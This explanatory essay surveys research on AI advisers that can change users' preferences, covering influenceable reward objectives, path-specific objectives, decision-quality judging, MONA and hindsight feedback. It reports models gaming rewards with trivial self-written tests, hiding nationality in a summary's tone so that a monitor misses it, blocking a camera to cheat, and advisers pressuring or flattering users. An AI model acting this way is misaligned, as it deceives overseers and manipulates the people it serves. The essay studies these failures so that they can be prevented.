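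The lawyer's judgement is more reliable before the conversation than after it because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person is happy to have been brainwashed. One of his commenters therefore calls a change legitimate if the person would trust it in advance. Many people refuse heroin, though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the desires it would give them. The lawyer might trust the opinion she would hold after a month of shadowing a nurse, but not the one she would hold after a month of flattery. The adviser could ask her about both, but it couldn't ask about every influence, and the commenter concedes that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

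### Eight ways to count changing wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward function R throughout. They let it depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the AI can change. Over H steps, the total is

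U = Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the AI's action and s_{t+1} is the situation that follows. Somebody has to decide which θ to use. The person's state at each moment (θ_t), at the end (θ_H) and at the start (θ_0) give three different objectives.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now rates a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. Once he believes in them, he rates a step with them at 100. Suppose each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and converting him earns 100. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the highest-scoring policy for any period longer than two steps.

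Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is closer to the lawyer's case. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will dislike it once he becomes one. The table sets out the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
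| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Fixes early wants in place; makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving those selves; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave their wants to develop as they would without it | Allows only inaction in most of the examples |
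| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Can still favour clickbait; makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen in advance | Somebody must choose the self; can still make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become; none may do worse than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

Standard training from human feedback is closest to the final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them. A reward based on the lawyer's satisfaction a year later works similarly.

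ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Its "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

E[U | θ, AI acts] ≥ E[U | θ, AI does nothing] for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no other passing policy would make one self better off without making another worse off. Let p be the lawyer's chance of becoming a nurse. Her present self values her prospects at 60 − 15p, and the nurse she might become values them at 30 + 50p. A message that only raises p lowers the first value, and a message that only lowers p lowers the second. The adviser is therefore not allowed to send any message that affects only her choice, even an accurate account of nursing.

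The adviser could still find her a better training course. Suppose p is 0.2 without the adviser, and the course makes nursing worth five points more to both selves. Her present self is then no worse off as long as p is at most 0.3, because 60 − 10 × 0.3 and 60 − 15 × 0.2 both equal 57. So the rule permits some help, but little where the selves disagree, which is where she most wants advice.

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that any general formula of this kind can succeed. They describe Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. If her case is given the same numbers as Bob's, the two are mathematically identical, but many people would accept nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A formula that receives only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least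 one of them wrong.

One could reply that the numbers leave out whatever makes the cases different, and a fuller description would include it. Carroll and colleagues grant this in principle but think it would be very hard to get everything relevant from people. A defender of real-time reward could also argue that if Bob's ratings are right, converting him is right. That assumes the −100 from one Bob and the 100 from another are on the same scale and can be added, which philosophers dispute.

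Carroll and colleagues use small, invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of whose wants count.

### The present self and the aspired-to self

Many people already have a picture of who they would like to become, and an adviser could use it. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they aspire to be, and gives advice that narrows the gap. If the user's aspirations seem to change, the adviser faces what Lang calls the anchoring problem. It can "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt the user's current aspirations.

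Suppose the lawyer told her adviser in January that she longed to be a nurse. In June, after failing a chemistry exam, she says that nursing isn't for her. Lang distinguishes three explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her in January, she may really have changed, or she may still want to be a nurse but disown the wish because it has become hard to live up to. An adviser that holds her to her January goal would nag her if she has really changed her mind, while one that adopts whatever goal she states now would help her make excuses if she hasn't.

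If she is sincere and knows her own mind, "I never wanted it" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer want it" suggests a real change. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, but not reliably. Huckleberry Finn, Lang's example, feels guilty about helping the slave Jim escape because he believes it is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his stated principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

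Lang proposes "co-reasoning". The adviser asks the lawyer what changed and whether goals she has since met once seemed too demanding, and it explains its own doubts. By default it supports the values she has endorsed after deliberation, though she can challenge them. It asks for more justification when a change is large, sudden and poorly explained. It never vetoes her decision, but it may refuse to update its view of her until it hears a good reason.

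Lang proposes a design but reports no trial of it. He recognises that users may believe what the adviser tells them about themselves, even when it is false, and then come to fit the description. To address this, he would let users choose how strongly the adviser may influence them, with a cautious default. He also says that co-reasoning requires a theory of which changes in values are genuine, so the adviser still has to make much the same distinction that Byrnes could not define. If its reward were the lawyer's satisfaction score, that reward would also depend on how it made the distinction. It would gain by treating her doubts in June as weakness if nurses tended to report higher satisfaction, and as a genuine change of heart if lawyers did.

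## Withholding reward for influence through chosen causal paths

Farquhar and colleagues designed path-specific objectives so that a developer who can't say which changes in a person are good can still stop rewarding the adviser for causing them. An early version appears in Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. In Taylor's example, an AI system maximises its reward but ignores any effect it has on the program that computes the reward, so it gains nothing by rewriting that program.

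### How the score works

The developer first divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part that the adviser may use freely. For the knee patient, Z might be the fear of becoming housebound, while the robust part includes the treatment, the exercises and the knee.

The developer then chooses a default action, m₀, such as sending the plain description of the two treatments, and estimates how Z would have developed after it. The training software scores the message the adviser really sent, m, as if everything else had responded to m but the patient's fear had developed as it would have after m₀:

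ordinary expected reward = E[R(m, Z(m))]

path-specific score = E[R(m, Z(m₀))]

If frightened patients choose surgery and surgery scores well, a frightening message raises the ordinary reward. It can't raise the path-specific score in this way, because no chain of arrows now leads from the message m to Z. This also removes the instrumental control incentive on Z. Both results hold even if the estimate of Z(m₀) is poor, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the message sent.

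Carey and colleagues had earlier suggested something similar for a system that picks posts to show people, which would predict what users would click if their opinions had not changed. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example in which the system suggests up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking a first panda post, but anyone who clicks it becomes so keen on pandas that they click all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, and five cat posts just under one. If the system ignores the change of opinion, it gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click, predicts about 0.66 clicks from the five, and shows cat posts instead.

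### Two demonstrations

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a small invented environment. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the ice cream is worth only 1. The short route would bring 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state. A standard agent pushes the person aside and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the short route, even after a push. Pushing therefore doesn't open that route in its scoring, and it takes the long route for 1.

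The path-specific agent's lower return is intended, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. If they had deducted 11 for pushing, the standard agent's behaviour would have earned −1 and the path-specific agent's would still have earned 1. That penalty would have been easy to write in this example, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write one.

The path-specific agent still responds to the person's actual position. In another version, it moved at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then took the short way, which was now open, and averaged 1.43 (0.9 after the deduction for pushing). An adviser trained like this could adapt if patient A's mother moved in and A stopped worrying about who would lift the child, but it would gain nothing by talking A out of the worry.

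The other demonstration uses a simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Neural networks learn to predict which of ten types of article each of ten types of user will click. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who get good recommendations come back more often. Periodically, the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favours networks that have made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good.

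They tried three scores. One held interests at their starting values, one let them develop as they would under random recommendations, and one let each user's favourite topic grow slightly more attractive at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time, but none stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because in this simulation people come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations cause more because they repeatedly show people the same topics. The networks therefore changed people's tastes by recommending accurately, even though they had no incentive to change them.

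Krueger and colleagues' own remedy was to move the networks between groups of users so that no network would benefit from its own influence. This worked in simpler tests but not in this simulation. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, moving the networks at first slowed learning and therefore drift, but later it improved accuracy, which led to more drift.

### When belief is the intended path

A recommender can still do a lot without changing its users' tastes, but an adviser works almost entirely by changing beliefs. In the knee diagram, the message affects the choice of treatment only through V, the patient's views.

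Suppose the developer treats all of V as delicate, with the plain description as the default. Every message is then scored as if the patient would choose surgery with a probability of 0.3, so every message scores 63. Pressure loses the six points it used to earn, but so does the frank account given to patient B, who has good reason to choose surgery after reading it. Training therefore no longer favors frank advice over pressure, or over saying nothing useful.

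*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports the same problem in two small games. In one, a player who is usually strong but occasionally weak wants to avoid an attack, and does best by always acting strong. When the researchers trained the player as if its behaviour could not affect the opponent's decision, it became honest and retreated when weak. In the other game, the player sees a hidden number and can get reward only through another player's bet on that number. The player learned nothing under the same training, which removed its only source of reward.

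The alternative, called shielding, tests each improved strategy for deception and keeps it only if it passes. Shielding found the best honest strategy in both games. The test compares what the other player believes with the truth in every possible situation, which is easy when the truth is a number from 0 to 2 but much harder in a conversation about somebody's knee.

The developer of an adviser could instead divide V. Beliefs about the treatments would count as robust, and fear, priorities and goodwill towards the adviser as delicate. Assume that pressure works only through fear and priorities, the hint to score high only through goodwill, and the frank account only through beliefs. The expected scores are then:

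| Message | Ordinary reward | All views frozen | Only fear, priorities and goodwill frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description (default) | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Frank account to patient A | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Frank account to patient B | 69 | 63 | 69 |
| Pressure on either patient | 69 | 63 | 63 |
| Plain description with a hint to score high | 71 | 63 | 63 |

In the last column, only the frank account to patient B earns more reward than the default. The adviser no longer gains reward by pressuring patient A, but it still does by presenting sound evidence.

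The result depends on the assumption that bad influence works through feelings and good influence through beliefs. But a message that exaggerates the success rate of surgery works through beliefs, so if it raised A's chance of choosing surgery to 0.9, it would still score 69. A message that gave true but one-sided facts would also be rewarded. The developer would therefore have to give credit only for influence through beliefs that the evidence supports. Someone would have to judge that evidence, and outcome rewards were appealing partly because they avoided the need for such judgments.

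Training only against the bad kind of influence is also risky. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, studied language models as the targets of influence. A model should keep its answer when a confident user merely insists, and change it when the user offers real evidence. Training for resistance alone also taught the model to resist new phrasings of pressure, but its measured responsiveness to evidence fell to 0.01. Fine-tuning on outputs achieved both aims only when the training explicitly listed both. Yang and Yeung's own method compares a model's answer under pressure with its answer when the pressure is absent. Researchers can run both versions on a model, but they can't return a patient to the state they were in before reading a message and try a different one.

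### What experiments cannot separate

To fill in the last column, the developer has to know how often B would choose surgery with the new beliefs and the old level of fear. A clinic can randomise which message patients receive but not how afraid they are. *Applying causal mediation methods to clinical trial data* explains that randomising a treatment allows a fair comparison of its overall effects, but an intermediate variable and the outcome may still share hidden causes. Patients who read the frank account and stay calm may be calmer people in general, or have less painful knees, and either could affect their choice.

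Sometimes the data contain no such patients. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that matches new players with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new players lose, overrate the weapon and buy it. Suppose the developer tells the system to ignore any change in how players rank the weapons. If the opponent fights with a mace, players also learn how to use a mace, and every player who learns this also overrates the mace. The system can then attribute the sale to the knowledge, which it is allowed to use, and keep promoting the mace. If one unusual player did learn about maces without overrating them, perhaps an artist who buys the mace for its looks, the system might decide how to treat everyone based on that player alone.

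The same could happen in the knee example. Suppose a message both informs and frightens everyone who reads it, and the share choosing surgery rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The message should score 69 if the information caused the rise and 63 if the fear did. Data from more patients of the same kind won't show which score is right.

Scoring a message is also difficult when a belief causes the fear. A patient reads that an untreated knee may get worse, believes it and becomes afraid. The belief affects the decision directly, which the developer permits, and also through fear, which the developer bars. To score the message, the developer must work out what the patient would decide with the new belief but with the fear that went with the old one. Statisticians call such a belief a recanting witness, because the calculation gives it one value on the direct path and another on the path through fear. *Graphical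 models for mediation analysis* (2018) sets out a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. In a diagram without hidden variables, and under a standard type of causal model, data can identify the effect along chosen paths if and only if those paths have no recanting witness.

That type of model also assumes that a patient's responses in different hypothetical worlds are independent. *Mediated probabilities of causation* calls an assumption of this kind "unenforceable even in a randomized experiment", since nobody can observe the same person in two such worlds. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) shows that analysts can identify one such path despite a recanting witness they have measured, but only if they make a cross-world assumption.

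Recanting witnesses are hard to avoid in a long course of advice. For example, how the knee feels after one month directly affects the final score, and it also affects how frightened the patient is in the second month. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify their objectives. A developer can compute the effects in a simulation by rerunning a simulated patient with any combination of beliefs and fears, but the adviser then learns what works on the simulated patient rather than on a real one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward for later consequences altogether, which still leaves manipulation within a single reply, such as flattery.

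A different division of the paths makes the problem easier. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) examines two intermediate variables where one affects the other. Let K be the patient's beliefs and F the fear, which depends on both the message and the beliefs. Its results then give:

- not identifiable without stronger assumptions: R(m, K(m), F(m₀, K(m₀)))
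- identifiable under standard assumptions: R(m, K(m), F(m₀, K(m)))

The identifiable score keeps the fear that comes from what the patient has learned and removes only the fear that comes from how the message is written. This also seems the better rule for advice, because someone who learns of a real danger has reason to be afraid, and the developer objects to the frightening delivery.

The clinic might be able to measure this score directly. According to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), when there is no recanting witness, path-specific effects equal the effects of ordinary interventions that set the parts of a treatment separately. Here the parts would be a message's evidence and its delivery. An editor could restate the evidence from the adviser's message in the tone of the plain description and send the result to a random sample of patients. Rewarding the adviser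 on those patients' scores would reward it for the evidence alone. But in some messages the evidence and delivery are hard to separate. The true story of the woman who danced at her daughter's wedding is evidence about recovery, and the same sentences that give the evidence also make it vivid. The editor also wouldn't correct the omission of the six weeks without lifting, because that is a choice of evidence. And if the clinic could reliably separate evidence from delivery, it might as well send every patient the edited version.

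### Influence without an incentive

Even a perfectly estimated score removes only the reward for changing the delicate state. The state's safety then depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the state are unlikely to harm it. They compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already cope with influences from many directions. The tastes in the recommendation simulation were not stable, and the fears of someone in chronic pain seem unlikely to be. A single example can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that one is stable.

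Side effects can also be systematic. The content that interests a person most, given how they see the world now, might also be the content that radicalises them, and a system rewarded only for interest would keep showing it. Similarly, the most informative account of an untreated knee might be the most frightening one. In an exchange under Armstrong and Gorman's post, one of the researchers behind the incentive analysis agreed that a variable can change as a side effect even where no control incentive exists. The researchers had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clear. The reply was that the danger is greater, because a system can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the person when permitted and barred variables carry the same information.

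Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition. An objective creates an incentive for influence, in their sense, if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing, whether or not the change helps to earn the reward. An auditor using this definition would have flagged the recommendation networks.

Developers can also penalise changes in a person's preferences or beliefs, whatever caused them. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared simulated recommenders with and without such a penalty. Without it, the recommendations scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time, but −0.08 by the preferences they started with. With the penalty, the figures were 5.28 and 6.21. This approach covers side effects, which path-specific objectives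 don't. But if it were applied to a patient's beliefs, it would penalise teaching, so the developer would again have to decide which changes to exempt.

### The choice of default

The path-specific score also depends on m₀, and no default is neutral. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. The developer can simulate it under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how it usually changes, or hold it at its present value. For the knee patient, this could mean simulating six months with the clinic's standard leaflet, assuming that fear fades a little each week, or using the fear recorded on the first day. Simulation is the most principled option but needs a good model of the patient. The first-day value needs only a questionnaire but becomes less realistic as the months pass.

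A bad default can withhold credit from good advice. Suppose the clinic's leaflet makes patients afraid to exercise, and the adviser's gentler wording would calm them enough to start. A developer who uses the leaflet as the default scores the advice as if patients were still afraid, so the adviser gets no reward for calming them. If the default is too reassuring, the developer scores the advice as if patients were calmer than they are, and training may favour a demanding exercise plan that frightened patients will soon abandon.

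The developer must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. This is easier than specifying which priorities a patient ought to have, because the developer only has to say what the adviser should not be rewarded for influencing. The drawback is that this withholds reward for helpful influence too. If the developer of the lawyer's career adviser marks her concern for status as delicate, the adviser gets no reward for changing that concern, whether it feeds it to keep her at the firm or helps her outgrow it.

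## Rewarding the quality of the decision when it was made

Path-specific objectives reward the result but withhold credit for some ways of reaching it. A developer could instead leave the result out of the reward and have a human or machine judge assess whether the advice or the decision was good at the time. The result can be a poor guide to that, as when a sensible operation turns out badly or a careless choice turns out well.

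### Decisions as bets

Ex ante decision quality is how good a decision was given what could be known when the person made it, whatever happened later. In symbols,

Q(d) = Σ_y P(y | d, I) × U(y)

Here d is the decision, I the information available at the time, y a possible result and U(y) the value of that result by the user's own priorities. Suppose surgery leaves 80% of patients like B with a score of 80 and the rest with 30, while physiotherapy reliably leads to a score of 60. Surgery then has an expected value of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 for B, compared with 60 for physiotherapy. Surgery was still the better decision even if B ends up with a score of 30.

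The information used to judge an adviser has to include what the adviser knew or could have found out. If an adviser falsely tells a patient that physiotherapy never works, the patient's choice of surgery is sensible given that belief. An adviser judged only by whether decisions fit the patient's beliefs could therefore get a better rating by lying.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can judge decisions without being swayed by results. They gave 20 students 15 short medical cases, all but one in matched pairs that differed only in outcome. In one pair, a 55-year-old man with chest pain has a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. He recovers in one version and dies in the other. The students knew the odds in both versions and rated the physician's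 decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. Across all the pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result even when the result gives no information about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias.

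The bias also appeared with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know, whereas the students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the case described. In another experiment, students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. Switching decks made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was poor, and less sense after a red card. Yet of the 29 students whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 692 people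 online and again found that outcomes affect ratings.

Baron and Hershey think judges should sometimes consider results. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as some evidence of a bad decision. People can also learn the odds in similar cases from a run of results.

### How many results it takes

An outcome reward gives B's sensible operation a low score whenever B is unlucky. But training averages over many cases, so luck cancels out if there are enough of them.

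Suppose one kind of advice succeeds for 80% of users and another for 70%. A standard formula gives the number of cases of each kind that a developer needs to tell them apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which means that if the two kinds of advice were equally good, the comparison would wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the comparison would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The developer therefore needs about 580 patients in all and has to follow each one for six months. If the success rates were 80% and 75%, the developer would need about 2,180 patients.

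A single result is weak evidence of how good the advice was. If a patient was equally likely to have received the better or the worse kind of advice, a success raises the probability that they received the better kind from 50% to only 53%, and a failure lowers it to 40%.

A service with millions of users could collect enough results for common questions, but perhaps not for a parent with a small child, a job on building sites and an unusual knee injury. A judge who reads the advice might notice at once that it doesn't mention the six weeks without lifting.

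More data also doesn't prevent steering. Pressure raises the average pain score, and a larger sample only makes that gain easier to detect. Steering is therefore a reason to judge decisions by their quality when they were made even if cases are plentiful, whereas luck is a reason to do so when cases are rare.

### Message, recommendation or decision

The judge could score the decision that the user makes after reading the message. The expected reward of a message m is then

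E[Q | m] = Σ_d P(d | m) × Q(d)

This improves on the pain score. If the judge knows patient A's priorities, the adviser no longer gains by pushing A towards surgery or hinting at high scores.

But the reward still rises with the chance that the user picks the judge's preferred option. If the adviser gives a frank account, A has a 0.3 chance of choosing surgery and the expected reward is 58.5. If the adviser presses A towards physiotherapy until the chance of surgery falls to 0.1, the expected reward rises to 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 60 = 59.5. Scoring the decision therefore gives the adviser an incentive to press users again, now towards what the judge thinks best. If nobody has told the judge about the small child, the judge will value surgery at 70 for A, and the adviser will gain by pressing A into an operation, as before.

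Scoring only the recommendation removes this gain. The reward is Q(r), where r is the option the adviser recommends, and it stays the same whether or not the user follows the recommendation. But some good recommendations are hard to follow. Suppose patients who stick to a demanding exercise plan end with a score of 75, those who stick to a gentler plan end with 65, and those who give up on either plan end with 50. One in five patients sticks to the demanding plan, and nine in ten stick to the gentle one. A judge who assumes that patients do as they are told will prefer the demanding plan, but its average score is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 50 = 55, compared with 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 50 = 63.5 for the gentle plan.

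The judge could estimate how many patients will give up and take that into account. But if the estimate depends on how the adviser words its message, the adviser is again rewarded for pressuring patients to persist. The developer could instead use a fixed estimate, based on earlier patients who received a standard explanation, but then the adviser would get no credit for explaining the exercises so well that more patients keep doing them.

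The judge could also score the message itself for accuracy, relevance and completeness. This would count against the one-sided selection and the open fear appeal, whatever the patient then did. But it could also reward advice that patients can't use. A twelve-page account of every possible complication is more complete than a single page, but a patient who stops reading on page two will learn less from it. Adding marks for clarity would help somewhat, although a judge who already understands knee problems may not notice what confuses a patient.

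It seems best to score the message and the recommendation and leave the user's decision out of the reward. The adviser then gets no reward when a user gives in to it. It can still raise its score by impressing the judge, so this approach depends heavily on how good the judge is.

### Forecasts in place of results

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that replaces later results with a judge's forecast of them. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, published it in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards of later steps, so it can reinforce an early message because of something that happened months afterwards. MONA trains each step only on

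r_MONA = r_now + r_approval

The first term is the immediate reward for the step. The second, the approval, is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer may be a person, an AI model, a prediction market or a research team, but the approval must not depend on what happened after the step.

Suppose the knee adviser talks to a patient every week. In the first week it plays up the patient's fear of becoming housebound, in the sixth week the patient agrees to surgery, and in the sixth month the pain score is high. Ordinary training could reinforce the frightening message because of that score. Under MONA, the reward for the message depends only on the overseer's judgement of it in the first week. Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that the system has no instrumental control incentive over later states or later rewards. It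 does have such an incentive over the current approval, so it can gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

Training each step separately need not lead to short-sighted behaviour. Suppose the overseer has ideal foresight and always approves a step by exactly the total reward that the best possible policy could still earn afterwards:

r_approval(s, a) = E[v*(s′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation and v* is the value of a situation under the best policy. A policy that always chooses the action that maximises r_now + E[v*(s′)] satisfies Bellman's condition for an optimal plan. So MONA with ideal foresight finds a policy as good as the best one ordinary reinforcement learning could find. If the forecast instead assumes that a particular expert takes over after each step, MONA's policy is at least as good as the expert's. A clinic could use this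 by asking what its best doctor could still achieve after a given message.

In both theorems, though, "good" means good by the original reward. If that reward is the pain score, an overseer with ideal foresight will approve a message that combines pressure with a hint to score high, because the overseer knows this brings 77 points. An adviser's overseer should therefore forecast the value to the patient, and approve only steps whose benefit the overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar risk with prediction markets, where traders may spot a hidden trick and raise their forecast because they expect it to increase the reward.

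### MONA in practice

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned every list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on proper tests the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same feedback on each step.

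In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded answer 70% of the time, and nationality always pointed to it. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model trained with MONA came close to that limit. The model with ordinary training exceeded it by hiding nationality in the summary's tone, describing identical finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality flagged almost nothing. An adviser could influence a patient through tone in the same way.

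The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which a software agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box fall in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that, with ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

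MONA's overseer in Camera Dropbox had excellent foresight, because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced this overseer with simple learned models. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.

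Approval that depends on results removes the protection. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate model that was no longer being trained, had it decide on the loan, and based the approval on how well it did. The summaries again included the applicant's nationality.

MONA also has a drawback. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder but that proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would have trouble learning such a move, since no overseer would have approved it beforehand. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement for this reason. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

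The more serious limit for an adviser is that the overseer's judgement is the only safeguard against manipulation within a single message, such as pressure or flattery.

### The case for hindsight

Liang and colleagues, who ran the shopping experiments described at the start, think early judgements are the problem. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore get a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. This doesn't work if the customer already knows the outcome when rating the advice.

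Waiting for real outcomes is slow and would mean letting people make bad purchases. The RLHS method therefore uses a language model to simulate what happens after the customer's decision, and collects the rating after that. The simulation can leave out the assistant's claims, so that even if it contains errors, the assistant can't cause them by what it says and has no reason to distort anything.

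The real score measured how well the simulated customers did. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so at most 1. In one experiment, training on immediate ratings produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a real score of −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher real score, 0.18. The real score was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately. In the study with human participants, the real scores were −0.16 after training on immediate ratings and 0.43 after training with hindsight.

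Other work also suggests that early judgements reward pleasing the judge. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, if agreeable answers are overrepresented among those the learned reward scores highly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that models trained on human feedback can become indifferent to truth. One symptom it lists is paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as the one-sided selection does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that most preference data capture what people want in the short term, so a model trained on these data may not serve people's long-term interests.

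### Timing and information

The shopping experiments compared an uninformed early judge with a better-informed later one. A judge who could see the table of product features would have known at once that neither television had 8K resolution, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from waiting and how much from the extra information.

Luck also played no part in whether a product met the requirement. The television's resolution was already fixed when the assistant described it, and the assistant could see whether it was 8K. Hindsight gave the judge evidence of what the assistant had known, which is one use of results that Baron and Hershey allow. A knee score after six months gives some evidence of what the adviser knew, but it also depends a good deal on luck.

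Hindsight feedback also leaves the assistant other ways to steer people. It stops the assistant from gaining when a customer rates a purchase too optimistically, but the customer still chooses under the influence of the message. The knee patient gives the pain score in hindsight, and pressure still raises it. Farquhar and colleagues give their variant of the loan experiment as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail.

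Their own experiments show that a system doesn't learn certain schemes when later results can't reinforce the early steps, but not that an overseer can resist a persuasive adviser. Under the theorem about incentives, the adviser still has a reason to try to persuade the overseer. Liang and colleagues found that customers were easy to fool.

The two findings are compatible. A developer can give the judge the patient's records, the medical evidence and anything else the adviser could see, without revealing the patient's outcome. This would help the judge catch the false claim about 8K resolution and keep later results out of the reward. It would help less against an accurate but charming message, because a judge who knows all the facts can still enjoy flattery.

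### Using results to correct the judge

Results from a run of similar cases can also be used to correct the judge's estimate of the odds, without rewarding any single piece of advice. This is the other use of results that Baron and Hershey consider legitimate.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed a way to do this when comparing AI systems. A cheap AI judge scores every answer, and a more expensive and reliable judgement covers a small sample. From the sample they estimate a function f that converts the cheap scores into the expensive ones. For each new system, they check on another small sample whether the conversion is still right on average:

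E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

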